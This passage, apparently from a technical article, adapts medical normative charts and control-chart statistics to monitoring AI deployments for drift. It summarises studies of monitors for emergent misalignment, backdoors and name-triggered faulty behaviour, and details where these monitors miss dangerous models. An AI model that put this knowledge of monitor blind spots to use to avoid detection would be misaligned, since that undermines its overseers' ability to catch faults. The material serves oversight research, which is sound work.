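| Correlation between dates | Standard deviation of a healthy change in z-score | Healthy deployments that plain subtraction flags at ±1.96 |
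|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.001% |

The low rates at the bottom of the table are a problem, because a rule that almost never flags a healthy deployment also misses most faulty ones. In simulations by Rehak Buckova and colleagues, the z-diff score had a false-alarm rate of 5% at every correlation, and it detected more true changes than subtraction whenever the correlation was above 0.5. The correlation in their brain data averaged 0.9.

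They applied the score to 98 people in the early stages of schizophrenia, scanned twice about a year apart. The patients' cortex was thinner than normal at the first scan, but in seven frontal regions it had moved back toward normal by the second. A conventional analysis of the same scans did not show this recovery. The finding applies to the group, and only a fraction of individual patients had significant changes. Similarly, a company might show that its homework helpers have drifted as a group before it can tell which ones have.

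Unlike a thrive line, the z-diff score doesn't allow for the starting point. Suppose a deployment falls from z = 2.0 to 0.6. With a correlation of 0.8, its z-diff score is −2.2, which looks unusual. But the expected second reading for a deployment that starts at 2.0 is 1.6, because part of the first reading was probably luck. On the thrive-line calculation, the score is (0.6 − 1.6)/√(1 − 0.8²) = −1.7, which is within the limits. *Conditional random slope* compared scores that allow for a child's starting point with scores that don't, and found that they agreed poorly on which children were growing abnormally. If the company is following up deployments *because* they had high readings, it should allow for the starting point, because otherwise many will seem to improve without any repair.

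Allowing for the starting point takes more data, because the company has to fit a model to many deployments that were each tested twice. In *Predicting developmental norms from baseline cortical thickness in longitudinal studies*, Seidel, Kaufmann and Wolfers (2026) fitted such a model to cortical thickness in 5,374 children and tested it on 805 others. Using each child's first scan improved the prediction for nearly every region. The resulting scores for girls and boys were also more sensitive to puberty, and showed a link to it in four regions where the ordinary chart's scores did not.

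### Where the correlation comes from

A chart built from single measurements can't supply ρ. To estimate it, the company needs stable controls, which are healthy deployments tested on both dates with no relevant change in between. For each control, it squares the difference between the actual change and the predicted one. The average of these squares, less a small correction for v², estimates 2s²(1 − ρ). If the corrected average is 14.4 and s is 6 points, then 1 − ρ is 14.4/72 = 0.2 and ρ is 0.8. A typical healthy change is √14.4, or 3.8 points.

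The company needs a good number of controls, which should not include the deployments under investigation. Van Buuren gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.86 for a correlation estimated at 0.8 from 100 individuals. The z-diff score of 2.2 in the example could then be from 1.9 to 2.7. With 200 individuals, the score's range narrows to 2.0 to 2.5. Brain studies often have far fewer controls. For example, Fraza, Rehák Bučková and colleagues (2025) had 53 controls for 408 patients in *Understanding individual neurodegenerative progression in Parkinson’s disease through normative modelling*.

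The controls also have to cover the same interval as the comparison. If a deployment's departure from the chart fades gradually, with a correlation of 0.95 from one month to the next, the correlation over a year is 0.95¹², or 0.54. A company that used the monthly figure for a yearly comparison would get z-diff scores three times too large. Fraza and colleagues assume that healthy people keep their centile over short to moderate intervals. This is plausible for the two years between their scans, but less so for a deployment, which may have new tools and different users within two months.

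Using the same prompts every month raises the correlation. In the original example, if each month used 180 new, independent prompts, sampling variation alone would make up a quarter of the variance, so the correlation could not exceed 0.75. Repeating the prompts removes the part of that variation caused by some prompts being harder than others.

A change shared by the controls during the interval inflates the estimate of normal fluctuation. If a silent update raises every control by 3 points, or half a standard deviation, the average squared change in z-score rises by 0.25, from 0.4 to 0.65. The score of 2.2 then falls to 1.7, because the company has counted the effect of the update as normal fluctuation. The company should therefore check the controls' average change before using them. In the schizophrenia study, the average z-diff score of 33 healthy controls did not differ significantly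 from zero in any brain region.

### Using every reading

A z-diff score uses two dates and ignores the readings in between, which contain information about direction. If a healthy deployment has a fixed level with random noise around it, one high reading makes that month's change too large and the next month's too small, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. A drifting deployment is more likely to keep moving the same way. But persistence alone doesn't prove a fault, because the healthy babies in Cambridge also tended to keep crossing centiles in the same direction during their first six months, and only later tended to cross back.

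Control charts, which manufacturers have long used to monitor production lines, are designed for a series of readings. The company first converts each monthly z-score into a departure from the deployment's own baseline:

x = (z − m) / √(1 − ρ).

Here m is the deployment's average z-score over an initial healthy period. If healthy deployments have fixed levels, √(1 − ρ) is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading. At a correlation ρ of 0.8, this standard deviation is 0.45 on the z-scale, or 2.7 points of deference.

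The simplest control chart raises an alarm whenever a single x is above +3 or below −3. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies this three-sigma rule to groups of AI agents with memory, but fixed limits soon gave false alarms as the agents learned. Because the rule doesn't use earlier readings, ten months in a row at +1.5 would not trigger it, even though such a run would be extremely unlikely if nothing had changed.

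A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds up the departures. Starting from zero, the company updates a running total after each reading:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k).

The method raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting an allowance k from each reading stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and k is usually half the shift that the company most wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period doesn't offset a later rise. With k = 0.25, readings of 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7 give totals of 0.35, 0.20, 0.85 and 1.30. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

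The run length is the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real change. The following figures are for independent readings with k = 0.25 and h = 8. Shifts are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Lasting shift | CUSUM run length | Three-sigma run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 370 | about 370 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 155 |
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
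| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two rules give equally few false alarms, but the CUSUM detects a small lasting shift about five times as fast. It still needs 29 readings, which take almost two and a half years with monthly tests or about seven months with weekly tests. However, a shift of 0.5 is only 1.3 points on the deference scale, and the company may accept missing it for a while. For a shift of 2.7 points, the CUSUM needs about 11 readings.

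The advantage largely disappears if the drift is steep. For the deployment that gains a point a month from a starting score of 17, both rules take roughly seven readings on average to detect the drift. By then its score is 24, only the 75th centile. Most of the benefit in this case comes from comparing the deployment with itself.

An EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) is an alternative to the CUSUM. After each reading, the company updates an average E:

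E = λx + (1 − λ) × previous E.

With λ = 0.1, the latest reading gets a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. The standard deviation of E settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.23, so alarm limits about 2.7 standard deviations from zero are at ±0.62. An EWMA chart detects small shifts about as quickly as a CUSUM does. It is also easier to explain to a customer, because E estimates how far the deployment currently is from its usual level, which a CUSUM total does not.

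### The deployment's own baseline

Running the CUSUM on the chart's z-scores, without a baseline for each deployment, would cause false alarms and miss real drift. With a correlation of 0.8, lasting differences between healthy deployments have a standard deviation of √0.8, or about 0.9, so roughly a sixth of healthy deployments average 0.9 or higher. A deployment averaging 0.9 would add about 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 to its total each month and set off the alarm in the 13th month without having changed. A deployment that usually averages −0.9 could rise to +0.2, a shift of about 2.5 noise standard deviations, while its upward total stayed near zero.

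The baseline has to be accurate, because an error in it affects the CUSUM in the same way as a lasting shift. If the company averages 12 readings, the baseline has a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29 noise standard deviations, which is more than the allowance k. When the baseline is too low by that amount, the run length for a healthy deployment falls from about 370 readings to fewer than 70. More readings reduce the error, but the deployment may already be drifting while the company collects them.

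All these run lengths also assume that the readings are independent. Real departures tend to persist, for instance because a school uses its homework helper for the same topic all term, or because an agent keeps its notes from one task to the next. This autocorrelation makes several high readings in a row much less surprising. If each departure has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the variance of a long sum triples, and the CUSUM's run length without any real change drops from about 370 readings to a few dozen.

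One remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and monitor only the prediction errors. These errors are nearly independent, but taking them also removes part of the drift. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, a lasting shift is only 58% as large relative to the noise as in the raw readings. If the company has enough stable deployments, a better remedy is to run the CUSUM on their complete histories and raise h until false alarms are as rare as intended. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this general approach of choosing the alarm limit under a reference regime. Xie also treats a system's interactions as a dependent process, since users react to earlier answers and the system takes in their feedback.

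### A test on 100-turn dialogues

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether calibrated detectors work within a single long conversation. At each of the 100 turns in a dialogue, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or a payment from a budget, and asked about the current state. A program calculated the exact answer, so no AI judge was needed.

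Şenol first measured how hard each type of question was for each model, in order to control the difficulty of the dialogues. Difficulty stayed the same in two of the five kinds of dialogue, and Şenol used these to measure the false-alarm rate. In the other three, it changed on a schedule, for example from easy to hard at turn 51. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each went through 30 dialogues under two conditions. The model saw either the whole conversation so far or only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

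When the system was given the whole conversation, its accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. With the summary, accuracy on the steady, easy dialogues stayed between 82% and 86% after turn 20. The decline with the whole conversation began at once, before any detector had a healthy baseline for comparison. Accuracy also collapsed in the dialogues meant to define normal behavior, and for most detector settings no alarm limit for accuracy could keep false alarms down to 5%.

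The summary condition was a fairer test of the detectors because only the scheduled changes remained. Şenol chose the rules using GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on average accuracy over the latest 20 turns caught 6 of 18 scheduled changes in Llama and 1 of 18 in Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on whether the model's reasoning contradicted itself raised alarms in 11 of 18 cases for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed.

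The monitor failed partly because its design prevented any alarm before turn 40, and some changes occurred at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on individual answers, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. It caught 14 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B but also gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues. Twelve dialogues are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, since the true rate could have been as high as 22% even if none of them had set off an alarm.

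The larger obstacle is that one conversation contains little information. Şenol calculates that, for a single check on the average of 20 right-or-wrong answers, accuracy must fall from 80% by at least 24 points to be detected 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Averaging six dialogues at the same turn reduces this to 10 points, and averaging 18 reduces it to 5. Checking after every turn requires a stricter limit, so accuracy must fall further to be detected. This favors charting deployments over single conversations, since each deployment has many conversations a month to average.

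The choice of measure matters as much as the amount of data. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording. A company that treated this similarity as a sign of reliability would have concluded that the system was improving.

These are older models on bookkeeping tasks. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, was excluded because it did too well on the hardest questions, so the study can't show whether current models decline in the same way. But the early collapse shows where a centile chart could help and where it could mislead. A chart needs no baseline from the conversation, because it compares turn 15 with turn 15 of other conversations. The collapse would be visible almost immediately on a chart built from dialogues in the summary condition. If the chart were built from dialogues with the whole conversation instead, the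 median would also fall to 10%, and a model that got nine answers in ten wrong would be at the 50th centile.

### Compared with ordinary tests for drift

Most monitoring doesn't use a reference population. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend a before-and-after test for medical AI that makes predictions, such as diagnoses. The operator measures performance in two periods and tests whether it has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, chosen in advance. Change-point methods such as CUSUM extend the comparison to a continuing series of readings.

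A before-and-after test checks whether a system has changed, while a z-diff score measures how unusual the change is compared with changes in stable systems. Suppose a deployment gives way on 20% of 5,000 independent test prompts in one month and on 23% in the next. The difference is more than three standard errors, so an ordinary test with no tolerance would report a clear change. But if stable deployments, tested in the same way, typically move by 4 points from month to month, the z-diff score is only 0.75, which is not unusual. Dolin and colleagues leave the tolerance, τ, to the operator's judgment of how large a decline matters in practice. Stable controls can't determine that, but they show which values of τ would constantly flag healthy deployments.

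The curves are useful when the covariates change. If a deployment's conversations grow from 10 turns to 40 because its users have longer tasks, a before-and-after test on live traffic will show a 12-point rise in deference, while the z-diff score subtracts the change that the chart predicts. This correction is accurate only if the curve's slope matches the change within a single deployment, and the brain study showed that the two can differ. The curves also help with a new deployment, which has no history to compare with, because the company can see whether the first score is extreme.

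When the covariates stay the same, the curves add little. If a deployment averages 10 turns on both dates, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are equal and cancel. For a bell-shaped measure, the z-diff score is then the change in points divided by the typical change among stable controls, which the company could calculate without a chart. A chart still helps with skewed measures, because a change of the same number of points can mean more at one end of the scale than at the other. But a company that puts the same questions to the same deployments every month has already removed most of the variation that the curves would adjust for. It would do better to spend its money on more controls and more frequent tests than on more elaborate curves.

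A centile chart adds nothing for operators with a single system and no comparable ones. They can run a CUSUM against the system's own history or, if the provider still offers the old version, give both versions the same questions. A chart is also an indirect way to detect a change that all deployments share. If an update makes all 400 deployments 3 points more deferential, each will have a z-diff score of only about 0.8. If the deployments' ordinary fluctuations are independent, the average of the 400 changes has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so comparing the two monthly averages would reveal the update at once.

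## Deciding what a flag means

A chart that treats the central 95% of healthy deployments as normal will flag the other 5%, even though they are healthy. Similarly, Timbrell (2024) points out in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that about 5% of people without a disease fall outside the normal range for a blood test. How likely a flag is to mean a fault depends on how many healthy deployments the company tests and how rare faults are.

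### False flags on deployments and on conversations

If the company charts 400 deployments on 10 measures and flags every z-score beyond ±1.96, it checks 4,000 z-scores a month. About 200 will be flagged even if nothing is wrong. If the measures are independent, about 40% of the deployments (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or 160, will have at least one flag. *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing* makes the same calculation for blood tests and gets a 23% chance of at least one abnormal result from 5 tests, 40% from 10 and 64% from 20. Measures of AI behavior are probably correlated, which would concentrate the flags in fewer deployments, but the average total would still be about 200.

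Flagging single conversations works much worse because bad ones are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is bad, and 80% of the bad ones score above the 97.5th centile of good ones. In a million conversations, 100 are bad, and the company flags 80 of them. It also flags 2.5% of the 999,900 good ones, or about 25,000. Only 0.3% of the flagged conversations are bad, so a reviewer would read about 300 to find one.

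*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, gives the general formula. If π is the share of items that are bad, Se the monitor's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, then

precision = π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)).

Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a defense that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the defense's interventions are justified. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, the share falls to about 8%, even though the defense works just as well. Operators rarely know the true attack rate, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates.

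Real tools have this problem too. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI models that check citations for errors. If 2% of citations are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty citations, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged many good ones. At a given rate of faults, a tool's precision depends on how much more likely it is to flag a bad item than a good one. That ratio is 32 for the monitor in the conversation example, while the figures for GPT-5.1 imply a ratio of only about 2.

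Faults in deployments are likely to be much more common than 1 in 10,000, partly because a fault can last for months. If 20 of the 400 deployments are faulty and 80% of those score above the 97.5th centile on the relevant measure, the company flags 16 faulty deployments and about 10 healthy ones, so more than 60% of the flags are correct. If only four deployments are faulty, about a quarter of the flags are correct, but the company can still manage to investigate all 13.

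The company should therefore flag whole deployments and use the scores of single conversations mainly as data about the deployment. A deployment with 1,000 conversations a month should have about 25 above the 97.5th centile. If it has 60, it is worth checking, even if most of the 60 are harmless. This won't help with a disaster that happens in only one conversation. To catch such a case, the company needs a detector built for the specific harm. Limiting the detector to conversations where that harm is most likely, such as those about medicines, makes its precision higher.

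### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a stricter cut-off. The table continues the example of a million conversations. It assumes that the z-scores of bad conversations follow a bell curve with an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts 80% of them above the 97.5th centile.

| Cut-off | Bad conversations flagged, out of 100 | Good conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
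|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th centile | 80 | 25,000 | 0.3% |
| 99th | 68 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 99.9th | 39 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 99.99th | 18 | 100 | 15% |

Even the strictest cut-off gives mostly false alarms, and it misses four out of five bad conversations.

Brain charts show the same trade-off. In *Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration*, Parker, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) compared 351 people whose Alzheimer's disease was confirmed after death with 351 healthy people of similar age and sex. They looked at brain regions that the disease is known to shrink. A score below the 1st centile was 93% to 98% specific, depending on the region, but identified only 7% to 20% of the patients. The cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was typically the 36th centile, which is well inside any normal range. It would be a poor cut-off for screening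 healthy people, because it would flag about a third of them.

The specificity figures also show that the chart's lower tail was inaccurate for these healthy people. Only 1% of them should have scored below the 1st centile, but 2% to 7% did. A company that relied on the stated centile could get several times as many false alarms as it had planned for.

#### Modeling the tail separately

Extreme-value models are meant to estimate the tail more accurately. Fraza, Zabihi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Extreme Value Statistics to Reconceptualize Psychopathology as Extreme Deviations*, borrow the technique from fields such as hydrology, where engineers use it to estimate the risk of floods. The analyst chooses a high threshold and fits a curve only to the scores above it. If y is the distance above the threshold, the share of those scores that lie even further out is

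(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. The choice of threshold is a compromise. If it is too high, there are too few scores to fit, and if it is too low, ordinary scores distort the curve. Fraza and colleagues tried several thresholds and looked for the lowest one above which the estimates were stable, which was around the 95th centile.

One of their measures was the volume of white matter hypointensities, a type of damage visible on brain scans. For z-scores above 1.96, they estimated a scale of 0.425 and a shape of −0.065. This means about 0.3% of the people above 1.96 would have a z-score above 4, compared with 0.13% under a bell curve. If a company's metric had the same tail and the company assumed a bell curve, it would get about two and a half times as many false alarms at a cut-off of 4 as it expected.

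The 0.3% estimate is imprecise, even with 397 people above the threshold. Moving the shape parameter by one standard error in either direction gives estimates from 0.1% to 0.7%. With 400 deployments, only about 20 would be above the 95th centile, far too few for this method. A company with a million conversations has plenty of data, although conversations from the same deployment are not independent.

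#### Correcting for many measures

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag across 4,000 tests to 5%, the company would have to use a cut-off of ±4.37. A faulty deployment with an average z-score of 2.8 would have only a 6% chance of being caught. Also, 400 deployments are too few to locate a centile that extreme.

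The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the share of flags that are false. The company first converts each z-score to a p-value, the probability that a healthy deployment would score at least that far from the median. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.10/4,000. It flags that result and all those ranked before it. If the 40th p-value is below 0.001, for example, the company can flag at least 40 results and expect about four to be false. The method is most useful when there are many faults, because if only one deployment has a problem, its p-value must be almost as small as under Bonferroni.

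#### Counting extreme scores

The company can also count how many of a deployment's measures are outside the normal range and investigate only deployments with several. With 10 independent measures, about 160 of 400 healthy deployments have at least one outside the range, 34 have at least two and 5 have at least three. If the measures are correlated, more healthy deployments will have several outside the range, so the company should set the limit from the counts it sees in healthy deployments.

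Brain researchers often use such counts. Rutherford and colleagues counted z-scores beyond ±2 in each brain region and found that extremely low values for cortical thickness were more common in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people. But every region had at least one person with an extreme value, so a single extreme value proves little.

A count ignores how extreme each score is. A z-score of 2.1 counts the same as a z-score of 6, so a deployment with a serious fault on one measure could rank below one that is slightly unusual on three. Fraza and colleagues also object that a count does not show which measure is mainly responsible. They prefer to model which measures tend to be extreme together, because two measures can be closely correlated in ordinary cases but rarely extreme at the same time. Their method found links with multiple sclerosis and alcohol use that a standard analysis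 of the same scans missed, although the standard analysis found slightly more links overall.

#### Testing again

Retesting flagged deployments on fresh questions is probably the best remedy, because it removes most flags caused by noise. It works well when the company compares each deployment with that deployment's own baseline, averaged over many months. If noise in one month's readings caused all 200 of that month's flags, only about five deployments would be flagged again in the same direction. But a second test also misses some real faults. If each test catches 80% of them, only 64% will be caught by both.

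A second test is less useful for a deployment that is unusual compared with others but has not changed. With a correlation of 0.8 between tests, a healthy deployment that scores 2.2 on the first has a 37% chance of exceeding 1.96 on the second, because most of what makes it unusual is permanent. The company would have to read the deployment's conversations to find out why it is unusual. Repeat tests also cost money. Gounden and Moodley (2025), in *What's in a number*, recommend better limits to help hospitals avoid unnecessary repeat tests.

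A second judge can read a flagged conversation, even though the conversation itself can't be repeated. In the example, this judge would read only the 25,000 flagged conversations instead of a million. If it recognizes 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, 72 bad and 250 good conversations remain flagged, and precision rises from 0.3% to 22%. This assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake a violent scene in a novel for a threat, the second reading won't remove that false alarm.

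### Unusual behavior and harmful behavior

None of these remedies can show that an unusual deployment is harmful. Rutherford and colleagues stress that they use "normative" in a purely statistical sense, and that a large deviation may even be a healthy adaptation. An AI deployment can likewise be unusual for a good reason. For example, a care home might tell its assistant not to argue with residents who have dementia. The assistant would then have one of the highest deference scores on the chart because it was following the care home's instructions.

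A score inside the range doesn't prove that a deployment is healthy either, since it may have a fault that doesn't affect the measure. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* makes both points about eye tests and recommends examining patients with unusual results more closely, not diagnosing them immediately. It also suggests treating results very close to a limit as uncertain. If all 400 deployments averaged 10 turns, the z = +2 limit would be 32 points, with a margin of error of about one point, so the company should not treat a score of 33 very differently from one of 31.

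#### A monitor that learned from harmful examples

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well internal readings can separate harmful change from harmless change. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their monitor checks a model repeatedly during training, in these steps:

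1. Before training, the researchers find a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they compare the model's activations under instructions to show the trait with those under instructions to do the opposite.
2. After every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved along each direction. This gives seven numbers.
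3. A statistical model uses the seven numbers to predict the percentage of the model's answers that are misaligned. The monitor raises a flag if the prediction is above 6%.

The researchers fitted the statistical model on four training datasets and tested it on three others, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning that GPT-4o rated more than 6% of their answers as misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. However, the monitor flagged the model before its misalignment rate exceeded 6% in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It flagged the model at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in four.

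Almost half of the checkpoints were dangerous, which is why about 98% of the monitor's flags were correct. If only 1% had been dangerous, about a third of the flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

The size of the drift was a much poorer guide to harm. Most of the movement in the seven traits was along a single axis, toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Two training runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved equally far along it, but the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. A centile chart of movement along this axis would have given both the same score. The two runs differed in their pattern across all seven traits, which the monitor used. When it was given only the position on the main axis, it missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

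A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained some copies of each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and other copies on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, harmless training caused 72% as much drift as dangerous training. But across the four models, at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous training.

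The monitor could tell harmful patterns from harmless ones because it had learned from examples with known misalignment rates. A normative model learns only from healthy units, so it could identify a combination of seven readings as rare, but not as dangerous. However, the monitor depends on having the right harmful examples. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when three sets of harmful advice were left out. It missed 68% after the removal of the extreme-sports data, the only remaining set that had made all four models dangerous.

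The monitor also didn't always work on other models. One version trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16% after it was retrained on that model's data. It failed on models that were misaligned at the start. A company could use such a monitor on models it trains itself, but would need to recalibrate it for each new one.

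#### Detectors that learned only from normal examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection is closer to a pure normative model. It learns what a model's internal activity looks like during normal behavior, then flags activity that differs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on models with a known fault. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types.

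One standard detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which is like a z-score for many measurements at once. It measures how far a set of activations is from the normal average, allowing for how much each activation usually varies and which ones vary together. The detector's average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, where random guessing scores 0.5.

The averages combine tasks with very different scores. On arithmetic, several detectors scored close to 1 with both models. On questions about city populations, the average across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two types of name. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average was about 0.5 for both models. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Using several together might not help much, because detectors based on activations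 tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A company with a new kind of fault would not know in advance whether its detector could pick it up.

A newer method does better at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well trusted data accounts for what the model does with a new input. The method detected several types of backdoor with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Evidence that it detects other kinds of fault is still preliminary.

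A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. In the conversation example, the imaginary monitor's flags were right about 0.3% of the time, yet its AUROC is almost exactly 0.98 if the scores follow bell curves. AUROC does not depend on how common bad cases are, so a company should ask for a detector's false-alarm rate at the cut-off it plans to use.

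### When harmful behavior is common

Conversely, a centile chart never flags a harmful fault that most deployments share, such as the sycophancy of gpt-5-chat-latest in the earlier example, because the fault is at the median.

Blood lead is a medical example. According to CDC's *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (2021), scientists know of no safe level of lead in a child's blood. The agency still sets its reference value at the 97.5th centile for American children aged one to five, to find children with more exposure than most. A child at the median is below the reference value but may still be harmed. If every child's blood lead level doubled, the 97.5th centile would double too, and the next update would again put 2.5% of children above the reference value.

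The deference chart could go wrong in the same way. At 10 turns, the median deployment gives way to false claims 20% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If customers can tolerate no more than 5%, more than 99% of the deployments are unacceptable, but nearly all of them fall within the chart's normal range. The chart also flags deployments that score below about 8%, which are the company's best.

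The alternative, which Burden recommends, is a fixed limit. Ozarda's *Distinguishing reference intervals and clinical decision limits* explains that laboratories use both kinds. A reference interval describes the usual results in healthy people, while a clinical decision limit marks a result associated with a much higher risk of harm or a specific disease. The two can be far apart. *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* found that flags based on reference intervals missed 70% of cases of one pattern of blood fats, partly because the intervals are wide compared with the decision limits in medical guidelines.

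A fixed limit should replace the centile in three situations:

- **The harm does not depend on what other systems do.** Revealing a customer's password is equally bad whether one deployment does it or all of them do.
- **The whole population may have the fault.** This is a particular risk when every deployment runs on the same model.
- **There are too few comparable systems to draw reliable curves.**

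Centiles are more useful for measures with no known harmful level, such as the length of answers or how often the assistant replies with a question. The company can also use a fixed limit and centiles for the same measure, with the limit to catch unacceptable behavior and the centiles to catch a deployment that is getting worse but is still within the limit.

A fixed limit requires a more accurate judge, because a judge's constant errors mostly cancel when the company compares deployments but not when it compares a deployment with a fixed number. The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If an assistant really gives way 5% of the time, it will score 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13%. Even an assistant that never gives way will score 10% and fail a 5% limit, so the company must correct the score for the judge's errors before applying the limit.

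### What to check after a flag

The company should rule out measurement problems before looking for a fault in the model. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes measurement errors, which change only the recorded value, from changes in the underlying process, which can also affect whatever depends on it. If an assistant has really become more deferential, pupils may argue for longer and teachers may complain more. If the deference score jumps and nothing else changes, the judge is a more likely cause.

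A sensible order is:

1. **Measurement.** Have the current judge score some old answers again, and check whether the judge, the test program or the test server has changed. See whether other deployments moved by a similar amount in the same month, and whether the change is larger than those in the null test.
2. **Covariates.** Check that the records of language, reasoning setting and conversation length are correct and that the chart covers those values. A deployment whose reasoning was switched off last month may be on the wrong curve.
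3. **Traffic.** Put the fixed questions to the deployment. If its answers are the same as before but its score on live conversations has moved, the users or their requests have probably changed.
4. **Model.** If the answers to the fixed questions have changed too, look for a new system prompt, new tools, accumulated notes or an update by the provider. Then read a sample of conversations to decide whether the change is harmful.

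The first three checks take fairly little effort, and skipping them can make the fourth misleading. An engineer who starts with the model may find a recent change to the system prompt and blame it for a jump that the judge caused. This order is only for finding the cause. If a flag suggests that an assistant is giving dangerous medical advice, the company should restrict the assistant before investigating.

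## Keeping the reference up to date

Every method so far compares new readings with curves the company fitted earlier. The comparison is fair only if healthy deployments still behave as they did when the company collected its reference data. Rehak Buckova and colleagues, who introduced the z-diff score, state this requirement as two assumptions. First, the norm must not depend on when researchers sample the population, so scanning a similar group five years earlier or later would have given the same curves, apart from chance. Second, people of the same age must be comparable whatever their year of birth, so a 60-year-old scanned in 2005 belongs on the same curve as one scanned in 2020.

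Statisticians call such a population stationary. Rehak Buckova and colleagues consider the assumptions indispensable but admit that they don't hold perfectly in the real world, because the environment and the make-up of the population change. The mismatch probably did little harm in their own study. The patients' two scans were about a year apart, and a year's births replace only about 1% of a human population, so the norm can't move far in that time.

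### Whether the assumptions can hold for AI

For the 400 deployments, the assumption about dates means that a chart fitted in January would look the same in June. A silent update would make this assumption false, and so would users gradually learning how to get their way. The underlying model's release date corresponds to a person's birth year, so deployments running on 2025 and 2026 models would also have to be comparable at the same conversation length. A model upgrade can replace all 400 deployments at once, whereas a human population changes gradually.

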